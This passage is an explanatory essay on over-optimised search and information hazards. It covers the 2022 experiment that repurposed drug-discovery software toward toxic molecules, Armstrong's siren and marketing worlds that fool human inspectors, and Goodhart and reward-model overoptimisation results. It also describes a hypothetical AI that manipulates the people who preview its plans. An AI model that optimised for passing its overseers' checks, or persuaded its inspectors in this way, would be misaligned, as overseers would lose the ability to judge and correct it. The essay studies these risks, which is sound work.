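# Information hazards in unconstrained optimisation: whether some outcomes are unsafe even to examine

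## What does it mean for an outcome to be unsafe to examine?

An unconstrained search looks through a very large set of options and returns the one that scores highest, with no limit on what it may consider or how hard it optimises. AI safety researchers discuss such searches because a very capable machine might one day use one to make an important choice, such as which plan to follow, which design to build or which future to aim for. Some of these researchers doubt that having people examine the answer before anyone acts on it would be an effective precaution. The answer may score highest because of a weakness in whoever judges it, and a person who studies it closely to find the fault may share that weakness. If so, some outcomes are unsafe to examine even if nobody brings them about.

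The claim that some outcomes are unsafe even to examine combines several claims, some ordinary and some very strange. Taken together, they sound like an old horror story about a book that drives its readers mad, so it helps to name each one before discussing them separately.

### The parts of a search

Suppose a town wants a new library and invites architects to send in drawings. A panel of five residents scores each of the thirty sets it receives out of a hundred, and the town builds the highest-scoring design. This is a search in three steps: generate candidates, score them, and return one.

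A candidate is one possible answer, plan or future that the search considers, here one set of drawings. The evaluator is whatever scores the candidates. In the town it is the panel, but it could be a trained model or a fixed formula, such as floor area divided by cost. The score is the mark the evaluator gives. The value is how good the candidate really is: whether the roof keeps the rain out, whether children can find the books, whether anyone still likes the place in twenty years. The panel never sees the value, so it makes its best guess from the drawings.

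An examiner is a person who looks at a candidate and so takes in its content. The panel members are both evaluators and examiners, so the difference between the two jobs is easy to miss. If the town scored the entries by formula instead, the formula would be the evaluator, and the mayor, who opens the winning folder, would be the only examiner. Bad drawings could get the wrong score from the formula, but only the mayor could be upset or tempted by them, or persuaded to take a different view of what libraries are for.

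The steps can also be strong or weak independently. In drug design, modern software can propose many new molecules, but according to *Hybrid artificial intelligence and quantum annealing as an optimization layer*, a 2026 paper on drug discovery, that does not by itself solve the problem of choosing the best among them. The town has a weak generator (thirty architects) and a fairly careful evaluator. Suppose it instead had a generator that worked through every set of drawings that would fit in a folder. Those drawings would include better libraries than any of the thirty architects would have thought of, but also buildings that the five residents would love on paper and that would fall down if built.

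### Four stages at which a candidate can matter

That beautiful, unsound library can be in the pile without doing anything to anybody. Between being possible and being built, a candidate passes through four stages:

1. It exists in the space of possibilities: someone could write it down, though perhaps nobody ever will.
2. A machine or a person computes it, so that it now sits in a memory or a file.
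3. An examiner sees it.
4. Somebody acts on it.

An outcome does no harm just by existing as a possibility. *ImagiChem*, a 2026 paper on generating drug-like molecules, estimates that there are up to 10^60 possible small molecules, far too many for anyone to search exhaustively. The medicines and poisons among them that nobody has worked out have no effect on anyone. So the claim that a large enough space contains terrible candidates that look wonderful is true but, on its own, fairly weak. The argument has to address how such a candidate gets from merely existing to the later stages.

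A computer can also generate an outcome without anyone seeing it. For example, a program may generate a million candidates, print one and discard the other 999,999 unseen.

A safeguard has to come before the harm starts, so it matters whether the harm comes from computing an outcome, seeing it or acting on it. "Look before you build" puts a check between seeing and acting, which is the right place if the harm comes from acting. If the harm comes from seeing the outcome, the check exposes the examiner to it, and if it comes from computing the outcome, the check is too late.

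### Bostrom's definition, and where it stops

The usual name for knowledge that does harm is "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. His paper catalogues these hazards but does not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

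Only a few entries in the catalogue are relevant to searches. Three of them concern what people might do with what they learn. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details; sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. Bostrom explains this last hazard in terms of search. An adversary has to look through countless ways of doing harm to find the effective ones, so anyone who points those out does part of the search for him.

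Other entries concern what information does to the person who receives it. Bostrom's example of a temptation hazard is a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid account of a fine wine. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid description, for example, can set off mental processes that the same facts in dry prose would not. A biasing hazard is true information that triggers or strengthens a bias. In one experiment, people who had watched a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. A neuropsychological hazard is a harmful effect that arises from the particular way human brains are built. The clearest real case is photosensitive epilepsy, in which flickering light or certain patterns can bring on a seizure. In 1997 a Japanese television cartoon with a strobing explosion sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance,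 though there were no reports of lasting damage.

All of this is about true information. Bostrom set false information aside because many of the ways it harms people are obvious. For example, people take a carcinogenic drug because someone says it is safe. The library that will fall down also looks like a case of harm from false information. The panel comes to believe, falsely, that the library is sound, so strictly speaking the drawings are not an information hazard.

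But a set of drawings could mislead without containing a false line, by showing the building only from its one good side, in the light this panel likes. That would be close to a biasing hazard, and Bostrom's definition would cover it. So the term "information hazard" fits some misleading candidates but has to be stretched to cover others. People who apply it to unconstrained searches generally mean the broader sense.

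### Four routes to harm

Four different things can go wrong with a candidate, and arguments about "unsafe outcomes" often slide from one to another without notice.

| Route | Harm begins when | Who suffers | Does rejecting the candidate prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate misleads the decision | somebody acts on it | whoever lives with the result | Yes |
| Reading it changes or injures the examiner | the examiner sees it | the examiner, to begin with | No |
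| Computing it does harm | the machine runs | any minds inside the computation | No |
| Its content is true and dangerous once known | somebody uses the knowledge | usually third parties | Not by itself |

The last column is the quickest way to tell them apart. If the only danger was that the panel would choose a bad library, the danger is over once the panel studies the drawings carefully and rejects them. Siren worlds and marketing worlds, the best-known examples in this literature, are imagined futures that win an inspector's approval without deserving it. In their simplest form, they are dangers of this kind.

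Examining a candidate can harm a panel member however she votes. If it gives her a seizure, voting against it does not undo the harm. The same holds for slower effects. A candidate might leave her with a craving, a fixed idea, or a changed sense of what a good library is. Some cases are mixed, since a person whose values have shifted will probably vote differently as well. A panel whose standards have changed may find no mistake when it reviews its decision, whereas a panel that was only misled could in principle discover one.

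Computing an outcome could cause harm even if the output is deleted unread. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be someone who can suffer, so a search through possible futures could hurt the people in them while it is still calculating the scores. This is usually called mindcrime.

Dangerous truths are unsafe to examine because they could enable the examiner, or the next person to hear of them, to do harm. Nobody is deceived, and the examiner may feel well. Rejecting the candidate does not make her forget what she learned. Bostrom's definition fits this route best, and there is a real and fairly recent example of it.

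### Forty thousand molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses software to look for medicines, typically for rare diseases. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, held one of its conferences on the misuse of new technology and asked the company to speak about how drug-discovery software could be used to cause harm. No one at the company had considered the question before. Fabio Urbina, who worked on the software, and Sean Ekins, who ran the company, decided to try it with their own software.

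In a short 2022 commentary, Urbina, Ekins, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi described an experiment with a program that generates new molecules and scores them. The score normally includes a penalty for predicted toxicity, but for the experiment the researchers turned the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than the known agents. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of lecture slides by Ekins, reproduces the first page of the commentary.

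In terms of the stages, the molecules had always existed as possibilities. The program computed them overnight, and a few people looked at some of them the next day. Nobody acted on them. The company neither made nor tested any of the molecules, and Ekins says in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that it stopped before looking into whether the new ones could be made.

In interviews for *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), an episode of the American radio programme Radiolab, Urbina and Ekins said they had thought of deleting everything and saying nothing. They decided to speak because other people could do the same thing, or might have done it already. Urbina encrypted the list and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. The submitted paper left out some details. Spiez Laboratory had approved it beforehand, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. In March 2022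 White House staff asked for a briefing and, at the end of it, for the data. Ekins refused to give it to them or to the scientists who wrote to him asking for it.

In Bostrom's terms, Ekins and his colleagues withheld the data and released the idea. It is not obvious that this was the right choice, and Ekins himself does not seem sure. He told Radiolab that it was bad enough to have put the article out, and one of the closing points in his slides is whether it should have been published at all. The article also drew a great deal of press coverage, creating an attention hazard. But it got chemists, governments and arms-control bodies talking about a problem that most of them had not considered.

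*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a press summary from Lentzos's university, King's College London, calls the 40,000 molecules "highly toxic", which goes further than the evidence. The company had 40,000 good scores from a model that predicts toxicity, not measurements of toxicity. Some of the scores were certainly right, because the program had rediscovered agents whose effects are known, and Ekins counts that as validation. Nobody knows whether the scores for the new molecules are right. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, sensibly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a search and how much it then turns up, but not that the particular structures are toxic.

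Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, thought the article was too alarmist. She told Radiolab that identifying a molecule is a long way from producing a weapon, and that scientists who tried to make existing agents more harmful very often failed. This is a good reason to think the hazard is smaller than the headlines suggested. It is less reassuring about a government with a large chemical programme, which has the skills that an amateur lacks.

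### Why the other routes are in dispute

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Ekins disagree about how large the danger is. Both accept, as almost everyone else does, that true information can be dangerous in the wrong hands. States classify documents and journals cut paragraphs on that assumption. The search in this case also worked as intended. Its operators asked for poisons, the program generated candidates, and the people who read the list understood what they were reading.

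The idea that a candidate might mislead its judges requires a stronger assumption, which is that even when the searchers want something good, a strong enough search will tend to give them something bad that careful inspection does not expose. A sceptic will say that the town should hire a structural engineer, but that may not help if the search is then, in effect, selecting drawings that get past the engineer as well.

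Information can certainly injure the person examining it in a narrow set of cases, since flashing images can cause seizures in people prone to them. But a cartoon that affects a sensitive minority is very different from a plan or picture that could overturn the judgement of a healthy adult who knows to be careful. Bostrom's examples show that information can affect a brain in ways other than by informing it, but they leave open how far such effects could go if something were optimising for them.

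Computing an outcome could itself cause harm only if a program that models a person closely enough can have experiences that matter morally. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, and testing how well people judge drawings, plans or futures would not settle the question.

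## What is the argument against searching all possible futures?

The argument grew out of attempts to give an AI good values without listing them all. Nobody has a complete list of what makes a future good, and people have changed their minds so often that any list written today would probably contain mistakes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that even if people cannot teach an AI their values, they may be able to teach it good methods for working out ethical questions. Bostrom called this approach "indirect normativity". EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes a typical form, in which an AI's values are specified by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

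### A goal defined by long reflection

The computer scientist Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, worked out what was, to his knowledge, the first precise version that would not obviously end terribly. In outline, it defines the AI's goal in three steps:

1. Take measurements of one person's brain and use them to pin down a mathematical model of it.
2. Imagine the modelled person in a hypothetical setting, where she has as long as she likes to think and a computer of practically unlimited power to help her.
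3. Whatever rule she finally settles on for scoring possible worlds becomes the AI's goal.

Nobody has to carry these steps out. They specify the goal, just as "the 10^100th digit of pi" specifies a digit that nobody has worked out, and the AI has to make its best guess at the answer. Similarly, the town with the library competition could build whatever the five residents would choose after a thousand years of study. A participant in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal on the internet forum LessWrong, described the simulated people as living inside the AI's goal definition, where their decisions determine the AI's values.

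Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that a machine could pursue the goal without further restrictions and not obviously bring about something terrible. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a LessWrong post from the same period, complained that he had really formalised a safe way of handing the problem to simulated humans. That seems fair, though handing the problem over is also the point of the proposal. A great deal therefore depends on what the simulated person does with her time and her computer.

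She might have the computer go through every possible future and show her the ones she would like best. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this would be a serious mistake and explained why in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), a LessWrong post that names Christiano's proposal as its inspiration. Christiano objected in the comments that the brute-force searches in his proposal were meant to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, not good worlds. He also could not see why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results.

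Christiano is presumably right about what he proposed, but nothing in the definition seems to stop the person it describes from running such a search if she thinks it is a good idea. So Armstrong's argument may work better as advice to her than as a refutation of Christiano.

Another objection to the proposal is hard to assess because its author declined to state it. According to *An argument against indirect normativity*, Christiano had heard the objection and agreed that it was serious. The author left out the details because they involved what LessWrong called "basilisks", ideas that supposedly endanger the people who think them through, and the forum did not allow its members to discuss these. One commenter thought the danger was blackmail, which might let a distant agent take control of an AI not designed to resist it. Another replied that the simulated people could also notice any problem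 that people can notice now. The post handled the information hazard poorly, because it told readers that they could work out the secret in about five minutes, and one commenter said that hearing of a dangerous secret made him want to know it.

### Letting someone look first

If a machine is going to choose the future, an obvious precaution is to have somebody look at its choice before it acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), considered this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), ten years before Armstrong's post. He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

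He then asked what would happen if this went wrong. The programmers could peek at the predicted outcome before doing anything irrevocable. Or they could appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the outcome and return only a 1 or a 0.

Yudkowsky worried mainly that the judge would reject a good future. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Some would have been glad to see slavery gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He was certain that something about a good distant future would horrify people today, precisely because things would have got better. But he also disliked the idea of nobody looking, since his general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. He left the matter open, saying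 that a finished theory might require a Last Judge and that setting one up safely would be "nontrivial".

So appearances mislead both Yudkowsky's judge, who rejects a good future, and Armstrong's inspectors, who accept a bad one. Limiting the judge to a single bit, yes or no, gives some protection against her rearranging the future to suit herself, but it does not limit what she sees or how seeing it affects her. Having a judge also does not settle what the AI should aim at. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that this question stays urgent, because nobody has a reliable way to tell a good aim from one whose success would be far worse than extinction.

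Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published a few months after Armstrong's post, also discusses looking at outcomes before acting. He describes a "genie-with-a-preview", a machine that responds to a command by showing the user the main results it predicts and asking for confirmation. He also considers the suggestion that an AI could be a mere tool, with no will of its own. He argues that if the tool works by searching very hard for something that meets the user's specification, it may find a solution that nobody intended. In his example, an evolutionary search for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal arrived at a makeshift radio, which picked up the signal from nearby computers.

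The researchers in that case were able to find out what had happened by examining the circuit because the search had optimised the circuit's signal, not their opinion of it. A preview has a good chance of working when nothing has selected the plan for its ability to get through the preview. Armstrong's argument is about searches that maximise people's approval.

### The argument in five steps

Armstrong starts with a machine that means harm and then removes it from the story. His reasoning goes like this:

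1. Suppose a superintelligent AI is evil and has concealed the fact. Its makers have confined it, so that all it can do is design futures, show them to people honestly, and bring about the ones they approve. Its only freedom is in choosing what to show.
2. People judge a future by their inspection criteria. These include their values, but also the ways they would look around in it, the measures they would use to summarise it, and any cunning plan they might think of for finding out what is really going on. Even all together, the criteria are much simpler than a whole universe.
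3. A clever enough designer can therefore produce a future that meets the criteria and fill the parts they do not reach with misery. This is a siren world.
4. If such a future is possible, it is possible whether or not anyone designs it. The evil AI is no longer needed.
5. A search through all possible futures will therefore come across siren worlds. And whichever future comes top will be the one that is best at winning approval, which is not the same as being the best.

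The first step assumes that the evil machine is honest, which may seem strange. One commenter could not see what would stop it from showing only bad futures disguised as good ones. Nothing would, and the story is meant to work that way, because the machine can do harm just by choosing which futures to show, even if everything it shows is true.

The third step depends on what a siren world would be like to look at. Armstrong mentions the crude possibility that a series of coloured flashes might somehow hack the human mind, but he spends much more time on a slow seduction that he thinks would work on him. The world at first looks complicated, wrong and rather frightening, with a hint of something worth looking into. As the viewer explores, he finds that it confirms his ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, including some he had never put into words. It prompts him to have philosophical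 insights of his own, and then confirms those too. Whenever he has a doubt, looking further resolves it. The suffering is in the details, at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach. Armstrong invites readers who believe they would be immune to picture the AI fooling someone else.

But this story is also a fair description of learning. A future that really was better than ours might well teach people things about their own values. An inspector could protect himself by refusing to let anything he saw change his mind, but then he would be in the position of the American of 1800.

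The fourth step is correct, but it shows only that siren worlds are possible, and that possibility does no harm by itself. Armstrong calls the evil AI an intuition pump, and at this point claims only that the chance of being seduced is not zero. The argument depends mostly on the fifth step.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong himself raises a doubt about whether siren worlds are likely to rank highest. A siren world has to contain both its horrors and an enormous apparatus for hiding them, which a good world doesn't need. It also seems easier to be happy than to be miserable while pretending to be happy. So among the futures that people would find very attractive, there may be far more good ones than sirens, and somebody who picked from the top of the list might well get a good one.

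He thinks this is a reasonable point about sirens, but that a different kind of future, which he calls a marketing world, would beat both. A marketing world is the future that does most to win the inspectors over, by any means available. It may be terrible in every other respect, though nobody has deliberately hidden evil in it. Marketing worlds are an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

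In a comment on his own post, Armstrong illustrates this with two superintelligences. One looks after happy people and mostly leaves them alone. The other has a population of puppets, which it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, and outside observers cannot detect this control. An observer then scores both worlds on a scale that everyone knows in advance. The puppets will score higher because their superintelligence can choose everything they do to raise the score, whereas the happy people do not act to prove their happiness to an observer.

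This change makes the argument stronger, because it no longer depends on malice or on anybody having a reason to hide suffering. It also makes the argument less frightening, since "may be terrible" is a weaker claim than "is full of torture". Some commenters doubted that a marketing world would be bad at all, arguing that wealth, education, liberty and other good things tend to come together.

One commenter suggested a way to detect the puppets. Because the AI hands over a design for a world, its makers could require the design to be in an open format, so that examiners or other AIs could read it and check whether the inhabitants were really free. This would probably catch a clumsy puppeteer. But reading the design is a way of inspecting a future, so it is part of the inspection criteria too, and the design of a whole universe would be too long for anyone to read in full.

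### Why adding checks may not help

Armstrong's reply to any proposal for a better check is that his inspection criteria already include it, because he defined them to cover every check that anyone would make. Suppose that people first filter the futures using a summary instead of looking at them directly, then run a more thorough automated test on whatever passes, and finally glance at the winner to make sure that nothing silly has happened. The search will now find whatever is best at passing the summary filter, passing the automated test and appealing to the person who glances at it.

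This is nearly true by definition, so it is hard to refute but easy to overstate. Extra checks do remove bad candidates. The town's structural engineer would catch most of the unsound designs among thirty entries, because the architects were not drawing with her blind spots in mind. But a search of all possible drawings would select an unsound design if even one escaped her notice and scored higher than the good ones. The claim about filters therefore holds only if the search is close to exhaustive and the checks have a gap somewhere. Armstrong allows for checks without a gap, but says that anyone who had them would already have solved the problem of defining what is good.

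If he is right, a good future cannot be defined by what people would think of it on seeing it. A commenter, probably Yudkowsky, wrote that this was why he had never regarded "what a human would think of a world", when seen through some defined window, as a workable alternative to his own proposal. Someone replied, more hopefully, that the interesting part was that limits on the search might make such an approach usable.

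### How would a siren reach anyone?

Nobody can list all possible futures, and no computer could simulate even one in full. A commenter who raised this said the thought experiment was too abstract to grip him, because he could not see how a siren might seduce him if it had no way to sing to him. Armstrong replied that Christiano's write-up had this problem, which is not a very convincing answer given what Christiano said about it. He also replied that people may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a decision, look quickly at the results, and approve or reject the decision. He admitted that this is less like a search and more like his original story, with the AI as designer.

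Another commenter expanded on this second answer, arguing that no search will find a siren world, or even a very good world, by chance, because there are far too many worlds to consider. In the commenter's view, the real risk is that people will build an AI and program it to give them whatever it predicts they will rate highest, which in effect tells it to design a siren world. The AI will spend far too much effort on appearances and may include dark things because the appearance somehow required them, though it will not hide anything out of malice.

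This seems to be the best form of the argument. It does not require anyone to enumerate the possibilities, just as an architect who knows the panel's tastes can design a library to please them without first drawing every possible one. It gives up Armstrong's aim of an argument that works without a designer, but this designer need not be evil, or even know the difference between a good future and a popular one.

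The first commenter still objected. He wrote that if people can trust an AI to answer questions, they could ask it to study human culture, learn what "good" means and explain it to them. If they cannot trust it, they should not let it explore possible futures. Armstrong more or less agreed, and counted this as a further argument against using an unfriendly AI under constraints. The dilemma is perhaps a little too simple, because people may not know which kind of AI they have, and that uncertainty is a large part of why they would want to inspect its plans.

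### Futures that are merely botched

Armstrong assumes that siren and marketing worlds are rare because they have to meet very particular conditions. One commenter suggested how similar worlds could be common. If an AI's makers get its values almost right, the future it creates might look fine to an inspector but lack something essential. There are many more ways to get an AI's values almost right than exactly right, so a large share of the attractive futures could have this flaw. Armstrong called this an interesting thought but did not try to answer it.

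The objection is awkward for him because the remedies he suggests rely on bad futures being much rarer than acceptable ones. But inspectors might find the flaw in a botched future through ordinary diligence, because it is an accident and, unlike in a siren world, the rest of the world hasn't been arranged to draw attention away from it.

Armstrong later softened his conclusion that the lesson was to avoid optimising. In reply to a reader, he said he had largely come round to the view that the lesson was only to avoid optimising naively, without allowing for everything people know about their own preferences and uncertainty. He thought that some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

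### When looking does the harm

In most of this discussion, a bad future causes harm after somebody approves it, but one comment describes a case where inspecting it causes the harm. The case involves a paperclip maximiser, the field's stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal, which is only to make as many paper clips as it can.

Suppose people are deciding whether to buy shares in a small AI company, and they have a device that shows the future that would follow from each choice. If they buy, the company will build a paperclip maximiser some years later. The maximiser can make paperclips only if it exists, and it is more likely to exist if the company gets the investment. It therefore has a reason to make its future appeal to the people who will view that future before deciding, and doing so takes very few of its resources.

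The commenter then supposes that the device works by showing a picture of a random spot on the Earth's surface. The maximiser covers the Earth with billboards, each carrying a very persuasive argument for building a paperclip maximiser and instructions for doing so. An inspector reads the billboard in the picture, is convinced and builds the maximiser, whether or not anybody buys the shares. According to the commenter, this way of inspecting futures could be lethal even for someone deciding which shoelace to lace first.

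Rejecting the future would not help here, because the inspector has already read the billboard. The case is also far-fetched. It requires the device to predict the future exactly enough to reproduce the wording of a sign, and to take into account the maximiser's own plans for the people watching. No forecast comes close to this. However, an AI that writes plans for people to read could present them with an argument without such exact prediction. The danger would still depend on the assumption that some wording could persuade a sensible person to build the thing.

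## Why might the top-scoring candidate be worse than an ordinary good one?

Armstrong's argument works only if the highest-scoring future is worse than many that score a little lower. It isn't obvious why it would be, since a score that is right on average is still some guide to value, and one would expect the top candidate to be among the better ones, even if it isn't the best. Whether it is among the better ones depends on how large the evaluator's worst mistakes are and whether they tend to favour bad candidates.

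We can treat a candidate's score as its value plus the evaluator's error. An evaluator is unbiased if its errors average to zero among candidates of any given value.

### Ordinary noise

Suppose the five residents judging the library designs have no prejudices but sometimes mark a design a little too high or too low. The winning design usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the panel happened to overrate it, so on average it is worth less than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

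Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the winner with the truly best design. The winner's score is at least as high as the best design's, and its value is no higher, so its score exceeds its value by at least as much as the best design's score exceeds its own. Because the panel is unbiased, that gap averages zero for the best design, so it must average zero or more for the winner.

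In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every option is worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85, the highest of four 1.03 and the highest of ten 1.54. Since the true value is zero, all of that is disappointment. When the options differ in value, the disappointment shrinks, because the best one is more likely to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the paper, replaced the original figures for this case, which came from a faulty simulation, but the pattern was the same. Shared errors also do less damage, because a panel that overrates all thirty designs equally has not favoured any of them.

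A search is only worth running if the candidates differ, so a more useful example lets value vary too. Let value and error each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let neither depend on the other. Simple arithmetic then gives these averages:

| Candidates searched | Winner's score | Winner's value | Value of the best candidate present |
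|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Half of the winner's score is luck, however many candidates there are. This kind of noise makes the winner worse than its score suggests, but still good. A candidate worth 2.3 is better than about 99 in 100, and the winner keeps improving as the search grows.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In this example that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate wins. The order would change only if the panel knew that some designs were harder to judge than others and marked those down more heavily. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get the probabilities for such a calculation. For libraries, the town could look at how earlier buildings turned out, but nobody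 has a record of earlier futures to compare with their scores.

### Rare, enormous mistakes

These reassuring results depend on the errors following a bell curve, in which large errors are very rare. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain why this matters in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 LessWrong post. Of the draws from a bell curve that land at least four standard deviations above the average, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. So a candidate with a very high score most likely has both a good value and a fairly lucky error, because luck alone is far less likely to produce that score.

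A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a level shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. When two heavy-tailed quantities add up to something huge, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary.

Suppose the panel marks every design perfectly out of 100, but a careless clerk copies out the results. One score in a hundred goes up by more than 10 points, one in a thousand by more than 100, one in ten thousand by more than 1,000, and so on. With thirty entries, there is about a 75% chance that no score has gained more than 10 points, and the town will probably get a good library. With a million entries, the largest gain will be somewhere around 100,000 points. The panel's marks then have almost no influence on which design wins, so the choice is close to random.

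Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They represent a search as a random choice among the candidates that score above some threshold, and a stronger search as a higher threshold. The result holds under four conditions:

- Value and error are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other.
- The average value is finite.
- The error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. For a very high level x, the chance that two separate errors add up to more than x is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds x.
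- The tail of value is much thinner than the tail of error. For some power p greater than 1, t^p times the chance that value exceeds t, divided by the chance that error exceeds t, shrinks to zero as t grows.

When the error has a heavy tail, the average value of the candidates above the threshold falls back to the average value of all candidates as the threshold rises. A candidate with a few extra units of value needs a slightly smaller error to clear the threshold, but far out in a heavy tail the smaller error is hardly any more likely, so the extra value barely improves the candidate's chance.

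The three researchers also prove a converse. If large errors become rare faster than any exponential curve and value has no upper limit, the average value above the threshold grows without limit.

A little selection raises the average value, but further selection lowers it again. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang found the same reversal in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, a higher score goes with a lower value among the top scorers. So an ordinary good candidate from some way down the list can be better than the winner.

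If value and error are independent, though, the top-scoring candidate can't be worse on average than a random pick. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post, proves this. For any given error, a candidate clears the score threshold only if its value is high enough to make up the rest, and requiring a minimum value can't lower the average value of the candidates that pass.

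If a search ends up no better than chance, the harm depends on how bad an average candidate is. An average entry in a competition to design a library is serviceable, but an average possible future is probably dreadful, or at least empty of anything people care about, so a search through possible futures that did no better than chance would be a disaster. Armstrong guessed in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that people would have to look through at least a trillion random worlds to find good ones.

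### What measurements of AI evaluators show

Some automated evaluators are easy to test, such as the reward models that companies commonly use to train language models. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate an answer. It scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model inevitably makes mistakes, so its score is only a proxy for what people want.

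Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They tested both models on 30,000 strings of random text fragments, and the larger one also on 16,000 chatbot-written passages, which were more natural. In most of these tests the scores roughly followed a bell curve, but the larger model's scores on random text were harder to classify. The researchers then used a method for attacking language models to search for strings that the larger model would overrate. The best string scored about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for the chatbot's usual output, a far smaller gap than the clerk's 100,000-point slips.

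This is mildly good news, but the researchers measured scores and had to infer the errors from them. They also sampled a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and a sample is likely to miss the rare mistakes that matter most.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of value should do little harm, so it is puzzling that earlier research had measured harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against a proxy reward model and tracked a second, "gold" score that stood for true quality. When training moved a model too far from where it had started, the gold score began to fall, which is called over-optimisation. They also tried best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. For the same amount of optimisation, training moved the model much further from its starting point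 than best-of-n did, so distance alone is a poor measure of how much optimisation has taken place.

Those experiments used models from 2022, which were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. The paper advised caution about extrapolating from the results and suggested that the patterns might break down once models could do this.

Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the puzzle is that the errors are not independent of value, because answers that a reward model overrates may tend to have features that people dislike. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

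### Mistakes that favour bad candidates

Even modest errors can ruin a search if they aren't independent of a candidate's true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value follows a bell curve, and the evaluator judges very good and very bad candidates perfectly but middling ones with unbiased, bell-curve noise. A sufficiently high score is then more likely to belong to a lucky middling candidate than to an excellent one. As the score threshold rises, the average value of the candidates above it falls to zero, the average for all candidates, even though the errors have no heavy tail.

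The appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post shows that the top-scoring candidate can also be worse than one picked at random, even when the evaluator is unbiased. This can happen when the evaluator's errors vary more for worse candidates.

For example, suppose the panel marks every sound library accurately, somewhere between 0 and 80. Unsound libraries are worth minus 100, but the panel is equally likely to give each one 100 or minus 300. Its marks for unsound libraries therefore average minus 100, so they are unbiased. But a single unsound design that gets 100 beats every sound one, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a design.

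Thomas and Kwa themselves doubt that errors are independent of a plan's true value in practice, because more complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and to be harder to judge. They add that some very good plans may be unusually easy to check, as a formal mathematical proof is.

A reviewer of their post more bluntly called the independence assumption implausible. People usually worry that a proxy works in familiar conditions and fails in others. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. An expert can ordinarily tell whether a research proposal is any good, but perhaps not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer did not expect that kind of failure to look anything like random noise, which seems right. If so, the theorems about independent errors are least informative about the candidates that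 worried Armstrong most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attempts a formal treatment without the independence assumption.

### When looking good uses up resources

Even without randomness, errors can favour bad candidates if raising the score uses up resources that would have raised the value.

Suppose each design has 100 units of money and effort to divide between welfare, which is whatever makes the library useful to its readers, and display, which is whatever makes the drawings impressive. A design's value is the number of units spent on welfare. The panel's score is welfare plus twice display.

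| Welfare | Display | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
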